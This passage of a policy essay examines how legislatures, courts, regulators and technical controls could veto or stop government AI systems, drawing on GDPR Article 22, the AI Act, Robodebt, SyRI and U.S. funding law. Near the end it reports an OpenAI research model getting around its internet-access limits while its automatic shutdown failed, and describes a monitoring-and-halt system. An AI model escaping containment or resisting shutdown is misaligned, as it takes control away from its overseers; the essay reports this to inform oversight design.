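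Altman's proposals include labels on AI-generated political material, penalties for running fake grassroots campaigns, and a mandatory debate period between a successful petition and the vote. He admits that people can already remove the labels. The debate period seems more useful, and the second e-ID law had something close to it, with nine months between its adoption and the vote. Such a delay gives journalists time to expose a fake campaign, but it protects the public from a harmful AI system only if the agency can't switch the system on before the vote.

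## Can one person refuse an automated decision, and does human review help?

European data protection law gives each person a right to refuse a decision that a machine makes alone, whereas a referendum needs thousands of people to object at the same time. But this right rarely stops a government from using a machine in the person's case. The person usually gets a human review after the machine has decided, and the evidence on how well people review these decisions is mixed.

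### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would clearly cover software that stops someone's housing benefit, but not software that sends their letter to the right department.

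Such a decision is lawful if the person has explicitly consented, if it is necessary for a contract with her, or if a law authorises it and protects her rights. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and consent means little if a claimant who refuses might go without money. Governments therefore rely mostly on the exception for automated decisions authorised by law. The GDPR's preamble mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions. In Germany, an agency may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision allows it and an official would have no discretion in the matter.

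Where a law like this authorises automated decisions, the claimant can't opt out. She can ask an official to review the decision, and she can give her side and challenge the result. Article 22 therefore does more to make parliaments legislate for automated decisions than to let individuals refuse them.

### How the SCHUFA ruling widened it

Article 22 covers only decisions, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having one body calculate a score and another act on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA used this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets and that its customers made the actual decisions.

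The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, the woman would have had no one to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank generally couldn't.

The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition that people don't need to invoke individually. So if an agency automates decisions without a law, a contract or consent, it acts unlawfully towards every claimant, including those who never complain. A parliament can authorise automation only through a law that requires measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, lets people at least obtain human intervention and contest the result, and respects the GDPR's other principles.

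The ruling matters for governments because they often divide work this way. If a central fraud unit scores claims and local caseworkers suspend the payments, the score could count as the decision even though a caseworker signs the suspension letter. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this reasoning to software that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work. The court sent the case back to a lower court to examine how much the software determined what employment counsellors did.

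The CJEU did not say how often an official must follow a score before the score counts as a decision. Following it almost always is enough, but following it 80% of the time might not be. An agency could also almost always follow a score because the score is almost always right.

### Weaker versions of the right

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction now covers only significant decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation may fully automate other decisions if it tells the person, lets them respond, and provides human intervention and a way to contest the result. A disability claim would still fall under the stricter rule because it involves health data, but a claim for council tax help based only on income might not.

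The British act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that phrase means. A government that wants to automate decisions can therefore influence which ones the rule covers.

The EU may loosen its own rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed data protection changes that would move away from the general ban in Article 22, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. A later draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to that article, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed the move. The member states agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The EU institutions will now negotiate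 with each other, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the original Article 22 still applies.

### One refusal, or a million

Even a full right to refuse would leave the system running for everyone else. Suppose a welfare ministry uses AI to decide 400,000 housing-benefit claims a year, and any claimant can insist that a human decide instead. A caseworker who decides eight claims a day can decide about 1,760 a year. If 1% of claimants refuse, the ministry needs three caseworkers for their claims and can keep using AI for the rest.

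Mass refusal is different because the ministry may not have kept enough caseworkers to handle it. With 20 caseworkers, it could handle about 35,000 refusals, or 9% of claims. Beyond that, it would have to hire more staff, make people wait, or give up the system. Making people wait would cost the least, and it would also penalize those who refuse. A claimant who needs rent money by Friday will probably accept an automated decision today rather than wait three months for a caseworker.

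Mass refusal has worked better against systems that need everyone's data. In 2021 the National Health Service planned to copy family doctors' records in England into a central database for research and planning. More than a million people opted out in one month, doctors also objected, and the government postponed the start date and then dropped it. In Australia, about 2.5 million people, roughly a tenth of the population, had opted out of a national electronic health record by early 2019, but it went ahead anyway. The number of refusals alone doesn't explain the difference, since the English plan had not yet started and its opponents had doctors' support.

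Neither system made decisions about people, and both let people opt out easily before anything happened. Most people an agency scores for fraud don't learn of the score until their payments stop. They also tend to have little money or time for a campaign. One claimant's lawsuit can do more than thousands of opt-outs if it leads a court to order the agency to stop using the system altogether.

### What the AI Act asks of human overseers

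The EU's AI Act takes another approach to individual cases by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, migration and access to essential services. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse any output, and halt them safely with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

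The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's own duties. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that a system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supervising authority. It must generally tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

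All this gives a caseworker more power than she has in many offices today. But she works for the agency that wants the system, and the claimant can't press the stop button. Article 26 also lets the agency organise its own resources, so the agency decides how many cases she reviews in an hour.

One part of the act comes closer to a real veto. If police want to use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect, they must request authorisation no later than 48 hours afterwards from a court, or from an administrative body whose decision is binding. If the court or body refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that search. But police don't need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the crime, and this exemption covers many ordinary investigations.

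The act also forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If national lawmakers consider this check disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to use the technology against someone.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes this partly to delays in writing the technical standards that developers would follow. The amending law on EUR-Lex sets new dates that depend on the type of system.

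| High-risk AI system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as policing, migration and access to benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under EU product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

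A benefits office that installs a system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore wait more than two and a half years before it has to comply. The July amendments also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

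In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined whether rules like these could work. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. The study first circulated in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal.

Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restricted decisions made solely by automated systems, as Article 22 does. Green thought these had the clearest flaw, because an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a person who approves everything. The restrictions also don't cover most of the controversial systems, which already leave the final decision to a human.

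Fourteen documents stressed that officials keep their discretion. Ten concerned American tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is in danger. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

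The other seven policies called for "meaningful" oversight. None defined it precisely, but they generally called for reviewers who can overrule the algorithm, understand it and weigh other evidence. Green found little experimental support for any of these requirements. People often overruled algorithms when they shouldn't have, explanations sometimes made them trust wrong answers more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

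Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than the original job. Green also argues that oversight rules give agencies someone to blame. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false face recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

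Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker software as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when people worried about its limits.

### How often officials overrule the machine

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud. The state later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings in which a person had some involvement. Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, but almost 10,000 people were still wrongly accused in the cases that had it. The two groups of cases could also have differed in other ways.

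Override rates vary enormously elsewhere.

| System | Share of outputs that officials changed or departed from |
|---|---|
| Polish job centres, sorting unemployed people into three groups | About 0.6% |
| Catalan prisons, predicting reoffending | 3.2% |
| Spanish police, predicting further domestic violence | About 5% |
| Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin | About 25% |

The Polish figure comes from research by the digital rights group Panoptykon. Clerks said they didn't change the computer's answer because they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors, and believed the process was objective. In Spain, police could raise a woman's risk score but not lower it, so even an officer who disagreed half the time might have changed few scores. Judges are used to deciding for themselves, and nobody could discipline them for ignoring the bail recommendation.

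Some European regulators have suggested that if reviewers almost always agree with a system, its decisions should count as solely automated. This test would cover the Polish job centres, but it could also cover a very accurate system with careful reviewers. Agencies could avoid the label by telling staff to disagree more often.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 300 wrong. A perfect reviewer overrules those 300, an override rate of 3%, and leaves no errors. A reviewer who overrules 300 decisions at random has the same override rate, but on average she corrects only nine errors and reverses 291 correct decisions. That leaves 582 errors, almost twice as many as with no review.

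### Separating accuracy from deference

To find out why officials agree with a machine, researchers need to know what the officials would have done without it. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County that randomly gave or withheld a risk assessment in 1,891 first hearings. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in about 30% of cases without the assessment and about 25% with it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and seeing the recommendation added about six percentage points. It didn't make the judge's decisions on cash bail detectably more accurate.

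This design measures how much a system influences officials, but not whether they change their minds out of good judgment or laziness. One way to tell is to show them outputs that are known to be wrong. A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did this by accident when a technical fault made its software, which scores reports of neglect and abuse, display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) worked out what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. A later study of the same hotline, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), found that staff also reduced racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was nine percentage points with staff making the decisions, and would have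 been 20 points if the algorithm had decided alone.

These are the best results for human review, and they count against the more sweeping version of Green's argument. The staff had information from the phone call that the software lacked, which probably helped. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less information.

Without such information, people can miss a bias completely. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

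People who defer too much to an algorithm may defer just as much to a human expert. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave participants in the Netherlands the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In three experiments, two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary. Still, if officials defer as much to a colleague, warning them about automation bias won't help much. The consequences are worse with a machine, though, because it can repeat the same mistake in every similar case.

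Time pressure and fear of blame need a different test. An agency could plant the same errors in the work of two randomly chosen groups of caseworkers and give one group twice as long per case. If the group with more time caught more errors, time pressure was part of the problem. To test for fear of blame, the agency could instead promise one group that nobody would be penalised for an honest override. Airports already run a similar check by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A benefits office would have to use invented claims, or correct the planted errors before anyone lost money.

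Small details of the software may affect how well human review works. Britain's Home Office has used a tool that recommends immigration cases for enforcement action. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. Requiring reasons can stop careless overrides, and Green lists it among the measures worth testing. But requiring them only for rejections makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it.

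Researchers also need to know which decisions were right, which is difficult in bail cases because nobody finds out whether a detained person would have fled. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) addressed this problem by comparing judges who were assigned similar cases more or less at random. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and 10% did better. Giving every judge the same power to override therefore leads to a few valuable corrections and many harmful ones.

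People can also benefit from an algorithm without always following it. In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2025) gave child protection workers access to risk scores for randomly selected families. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by more than a quarter, even though the workers did not simply follow the scores. The rate at which workers overrode the scores would have been a poor measure of that success.

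### Testing the reviewers before using the system

Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm in important decisions before they adopt it. An agency would first have to explain why the algorithm suits the decision. Green would prohibit some uses, including face recognition by police, however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, whether an algorithm is suitable would depend on how reliable it is and how much the decision needs individual judgment.

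Deciding who is old enough for a free bus pass takes almost no judgment, so a reliable system could do it alone, and more human involvement might only add mistakes. Disability claims take much more judgment, so a person would decide them by default, and the agency could add an algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved people's decisions. The agency would test the algorithm first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with its own staff. After launch, it would keep recording when officials override the algorithm, because their habits change.

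The agency would then publish its evidence and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved. For cities, Green suggests a council vote like the one that Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires for surveillance technology. This would replace an ineffective check on each case with a possible veto over the whole system, and would make the people who chose the system responsible instead of the clerk who used it.

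For state and federal agencies, however, Green suggests a process like notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a plan and responds to public comments. Courts can overturn a plan if the agency ignored serious objections, but the agency makes the final decision. At the federal level, Green's scheme would therefore need something like O'Keefe's vote in Congress to give anyone outside the agency the power to refuse.

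## What makes officials obey a veto?

If Congress refused to approve an AI system, the agency that wanted it could still switch it on. The refusal would then matter only if someone faced consequences for defying it, or if someone outside the agency could find out and stop the system.

### The Antideficiency Act

O'Keefe's model for punishing defiance is the Antideficiency Act, a set of provisions Congress began passing in 1870. Agencies used to spend a year's money in a few months and ask for more, so Congress had to provide it or let the work stop. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Act bars federal employees from spending or committing money that Congress has not provided. Employees who break it can lose their jobs, and those who do so knowingly and wilfully can be fined up to $5,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both.

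Nobody has received a criminal penalty under the Act, according to Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025). Lesser penalties are rare too. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counted eight employees suspended or removed since 2005. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarises nine violations that agencies reported that year. None of the agencies called its violation wilful, and the heaviest punishment any of them mentioned was verbal counselling for an official responsible for $102 million of overspending on National Guard bonuses.

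One of the nine was a breach of Congress's rule that the Department of Agriculture not sign technology contracts above $25,000 without written approval from its chief information officer. In September 2021 an office in the department committed $2.56 million to vehicle-tracking software and devices without that approval. The department noticed in late 2023 and told Congress in January 2025. By then the contracting officer had left, and the department concluded that the officer hadn't realised the purchase counted as information technology. An official who bought a forbidden AI system could offer the same excuse.

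Still, agencies mostly obey the Act. For more than a century they kept working when their funding lapsed. In 1980 the attorney general concluded that the Act required most of them to stop, and since then they have sent staff home in every long shutdown, including the one that lasted 42 full days in 2025. The American Action Forum thinks the possibility of a felony charge improves compliance. The government's lawyers probably matter at least as much, since agencies changed their behaviour after the 1980 opinion without any prosecutions.

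David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, told Roll Call that both of the Antideficiency Act's remedies, prosecution and discipline, depend on agencies under the White House's control. That is a serious weakness if the president wants to break the law. During the 2025 shutdown, Trump told the Pentagon to pay troops with money meant partly for research and procurement, and his administration maintained that this was legal. A later administration has five years to prosecute, but Biden's administration brought no cases over the violations GAO had alleged in the 2018–19 shutdown.

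O'Keefe would also punish vendors who wilfully help with an illegal deployment. Vendors may be easier to deter than officials, because a company expects to deal with the next administration too. Congress could also forbid agencies to pay for an unapproved system. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can already sue a contractor that knowingly bills the government for charges that aren't allowed, and keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. But the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss such a case, and courts usually agree.

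Cutting off funding is harder with AI than with aircraft. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. The Justice Department also reads the Antideficiency Act as allowing services that are truly free. A funding ban would therefore have to cover the staff time and computing used to run a system, as well as its price.

Where Congress puts the ban also matters. GAO thinks spending money on something any statute forbids violates the Antideficiency Act. The Justice Department thinks it does so only if the restriction is in the law that provided the money. On that view, an official who broke a separate AI statute would escape the Act's penalties. To prevent this, Congress could repeat the ban in every spending law, every year, or write penalties into the ban itself, as O'Keefe proposes.

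### How a Dutch court ended SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials at the Dutch social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). It is hard to say how many people it screened, because the government did not have to tell people they had been screened.

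The ministry could have stopped SyRI at any time, and parliament could have repealed the law behind it. Local authorities could also decline to take part, and Rotterdam pulled out in 2019. Five organisations and two individuals sued in 2018. Dutch law lets some organisations sue in the public interest, so the case did not depend on finding someone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* summarizes the ruling of 5 February 2020 that the law violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. The state had refused to reveal how the system calculated risk, partly because fraudsters might adapt. The court counted this secrecy against the state because nobody could check whether the intrusion was justified. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* describes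 the outcome as an order to stop using SyRI. The court's summary mentions only the law, but without a valid law the agencies had no legal basis for continuing to use the system, and the government did not appeal.

The ruling came about six years after the law, and the lawsuit took up the last two of those years. In 2024 parliament passed a broader law on data sharing, which critics call "Super SyRI". The judges had stopped one version but left the legislature free to write another, as happened in Germany after the ruling on police databases.

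### Why Robodebt lasted four years

In 2015, Australia's government began testing a scheme to find people who had received too much welfare. It automated most of the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, in 2016. The software took a person's yearly income from tax office records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what they had earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging spread her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. People in her position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people.

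Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, so they set no precedent. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other people couldn't use them. The ombudsman also investigated but could only make recommendations, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.

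A minister or department head could have ended Australia's Robodebt scheme at any time, but the tribunal could cancel only the debt it was reviewing. A federal court could rule on the method, but when Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero, which left little for the court to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on income averaging alone, and a week later it conceded that Amato's debt was invalid. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million.

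After the royal commission reported in 2023, a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. The public service could not discipline those who had left, just as the Department of Agriculture could do nothing about its contracting officer.

### Decisions that don't count

Robodebt became very expensive once the Australian government admitted that its debts had no legal force. Congress could likewise write a ban on AI that makes any decision by an unapproved system invalid. This wouldn't require a prosecutor, and it would give an agency's budget office a reason to object before the system launches.

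If an illegal system granted 7,000 claims and refused 3,000, though, cancelling every decision would take money from 7,000 people who had done nothing wrong. It would be fairer to let each claimant choose whether to have their decision cancelled.

Surveillance is a harder case because it often produces no decision to cancel. The federal wiretap law keeps illegally intercepted calls out of court, and a similar rule could exclude evidence from an unapproved AI system. But if the system flags a warehouse, detectives might collect ordinary evidence there and never mention the tip. Defendants would need a right to know whether AI prompted the investigation. Even then, some guilty people would go free because an agency broke the rules.

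An injunction can stop a system before it does more harm, but often only for the person who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't block a policy for everyone else. Someone who wants to stop a whole system must therefore bring a class action or persuade a court to set aside the agency's decision to adopt it. If officials ignored the court's order, the court would rely on marshals who work for the Justice Department to enforce it.

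### Getting into court

Many people affected by a government AI system would never get a hearing before a judge. To sue in an American federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages for the false label because the company had not sent their reports to another business. A person with a false fraud score in a government database might have the same problem until somebody acts on the score.

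She may also never learn of the score. If an intelligence agency runs the system, the government can argue that a lawsuit would expose state secrets. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued over the National Security Agency's monitoring of internet cables. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to continue, but ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. In the SyRI case, by contrast, the state's secrecy had helped the people challenging it.

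Suing would not be much easier for members of Congress. Super told Roll Call that the Supreme Court generally sees no injury to Congress that would let Congress sue the executive, and expects it to protect itself in other ways, such as withholding money. He pointed out that withholding money fails if the administration spends without a valid appropriation. It's also unclear whether private citizens could enforce the Antideficiency Act. According to Roll Call, federal employees who sued might at most win the right to refuse to make improper payments, which wouldn't help if software made the payments.

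Other countries give legislators automatic standing. A quarter of the members of Germany's Bundestag can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, even if it has not injured any of them. A similar right to challenge government AI would need to cover deployments as well as laws, or challenges would fail as the Albanian one against Diella did.

Congress can't copy this because the Constitution requires plaintiffs in federal court to have suffered an injury, whatever a statute says. It could instead offer a share of the penalty to anyone who exposes a vendor's part in an illegal deployment, since the Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such a share gives a whistleblower standing to sue. The federal rule doesn't bind state courts, so states could let any resident sue, as the ACLU's model ordinance does for cities.

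The losing side in every vote might go to court to delay the system. Letting plaintiffs ask only whether the required body had approved the system in use would reduce this risk, because a judge could often answer that from the records within days and leave the system's merits to the legislature.

### Registers that agencies can't ignore

People could learn from a public register that there is something to challenge, but the American inventories do this job poorly. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that the descriptions are typically one sentence long. GAO found that the tax agency's inventory left out several AI tools that officials had under contract to help build criminal cases.

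An agency currently loses almost nothing by leaving a system out of the register. That would change if every decision letter had to carry the system's register number and claimants could cancel unfavourable decisions made by unregistered systems. The letter would also help claimants establish standing, because it would link the system to a specific loss. This would work for benefits and permits, but not for surveillance, where there is no letter. For secret systems, the best substitute might be a confidential register that judges and an opposition-led committee could search.

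### When the executive polices itself

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) already has a rule that looks like an automatic veto. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets the safeguards that agencies must apply to AI uses they label "high-impact". If a use still lacked them on 3 April 2026, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

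Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would make people less safe or unacceptably impede critical operations. That officer is also supposed to "champion" the agency's AI goals. The memo exempts small, short pilots and the intelligence agencies, doesn't cover national security systems, and gives the public no rights.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the AI risk management deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). It also reported that Homeland Security did not publish its updated AI inventory until July (*Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*).

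| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed its entries for 90 uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| State | Retired one use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use; still had one that did not meet every requirement |
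| Homeland Security | Retired some uses, relabelled others, and moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" after months in operation |

Agencies did stop using some systems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending, though it is unclear whether the memo was the reason. FedScoop reported that the agency was already using its face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, in the field before the app's impact assessment was finished. Nobody outside the executive branch could use the deadline to force agents to stop using it.

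Agencies used few waivers, probably because relabelling a system is easier. An agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. If it decides that a system isn't high-impact, none of the requirements apply, and OMB gets the paperwork only if it asks. One of the few waivers FedScoop found was for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the Energy Department had already labelled not high-impact.

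The "high-impact" label is also becoming narrower. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that evaluates job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The experiments on human review give little reason to expect busy officials to do this review well.

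OMB's memo M-25-21 probably improved some AI systems, and it is cheaper than a lawsuit. But each agency judges its own compliance and can exempt itself from the requirements, and OMB can rewrite the memo at any time.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

An inspector general can find AI systems that an agency left out of its inventory. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the agency accepted all six of the inspector's recommendations, but the inspector had no power to switch the pilot off.

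To enforce a veto, an inspector would need access to the systems, the power to suspend them, and protection from dismissal. American inspectors general have good legal rights of access but little power to suspend systems and little protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. European data protection authorities come closer to meeting these requirements, because they can order a public body to stop processing personal data.

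Inspectors also need tips. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, told senior officials in detail why it was treating people unfairly, but Robodebt continued for more than two years afterward. Protecting her from reprisals would not have been enough, because the officials she told did not want to act. A whistleblower law for AI should let staff report to someone who can suspend the system. It should also cover the vendor's engineers, who may be the only people who know that a forbidden feature is switched on.

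### Emergencies

The strongest objection to strict enforcement is that it could kill people. Suppose an earthquake buries several thousand people while Congress is in recess, and an agency has an unapproved AI system that can find the victims from phone signals and drone video. People under rubble have a few days at most, but officials who face prison for using the system may hesitate.

Any workable ban therefore needs an emergency exception, but defining it narrowly isn't enough to stop agencies from exceeding it. The Antideficiency Act lets agencies act without funding to protect life or property, and in 1990 Congress excluded regular government work unless stopping it would pose an imminent threat. The tax agency nevertheless processed incoming payments during a shutdown. GAO found in 2021 that this had violated the Act, and the agency did it again in 2025.

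A time limit is harder to reinterpret. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise national security wiretaps for up to seven days without a court order. If the court then refuses to approve the wiretap, the government generally can't use what it collected. The earthquake system could run on similar terms. The agency would tell an inspector and the leaders of both parties within 24 hours, and the system would shut down after seven days unless Congress approved it. Nobody could use the phone data for anything except the rescue.

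The exception must expire automatically, and the president must not be able to renew it alone. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets presidents extend an emergency every year, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025. Seven days can be enough for Congress to act, since it authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks within three days of the attacks. If Congress physically could not meet, a court could grant one extension.

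Switching off a system already in use can also lead to deaths. One of the uses that Homeland Security retired in 2026 had helped the Coast Guard spot people in distress in the water since 2024. It is unclear why the department retired it or what replaced it. A court or inspector who stops a system like that should give the agency time to bring back the old method, but set a deadline so the agency can't stall. Robodebt could have stopped immediately, because a debt can wait while someone checks it.

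## Can technical controls make a veto hard to ignore?

Most legal penalties come after an agency has defied a veto. A technical control can make defiance difficult, because the agency can't run the system without someone else's cooperation. The simplest control is to run the system on a computer the agency doesn't own.

### Hosting that someone else can suspend

When an agency uses a model in a supplier's cloud, its software sends the supplier a request, such as a benefit claim to assess. The supplier checks that the agency's account is authorised, runs the model and returns the answer. The supplier can suspend the service by cancelling the authorisation, which makes the next request fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to control AI through hardware and rated this one usable now, since cloud companies already cut off customers who break their terms.

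OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system the company described in November 2026, halts the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job asks to run the model, the computers check its permission and refuse. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking afresh each time. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request.

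Two months earlier, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A benefits system that decides two claims a second would decide 70 more claims in 35 seconds, and 18,000 in two and a half hours. Both delays are much shorter than the weeks a parliamentary committee may need to meet and vote.

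Control Room isn't a veto, because OpenAI runs both the models and the switch. A public veto would require the host to suspend the service when a court or an officer of the legislature ordered it, without asking the agency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models on a government order. But the secretary of homeland security would give the order, and only after an incident such as ten deaths or an AI system's sabotage of its own shutdown. This would let the executive stop companies' models, but a veto over government AI has to belong to someone outside the executive.

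A determined government could sign a contract with a second supplier, pressure the host to keep the service running, or move the system onto its own computers. Ansari notes that a cloud company has no control over machines its customers own.

### A contract framework from a former DeepMind researcher

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind after Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Turner had complained that Google "can't veto usage". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google had also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Turner has since published a framework for government AI contracts, designed with Google in mind.

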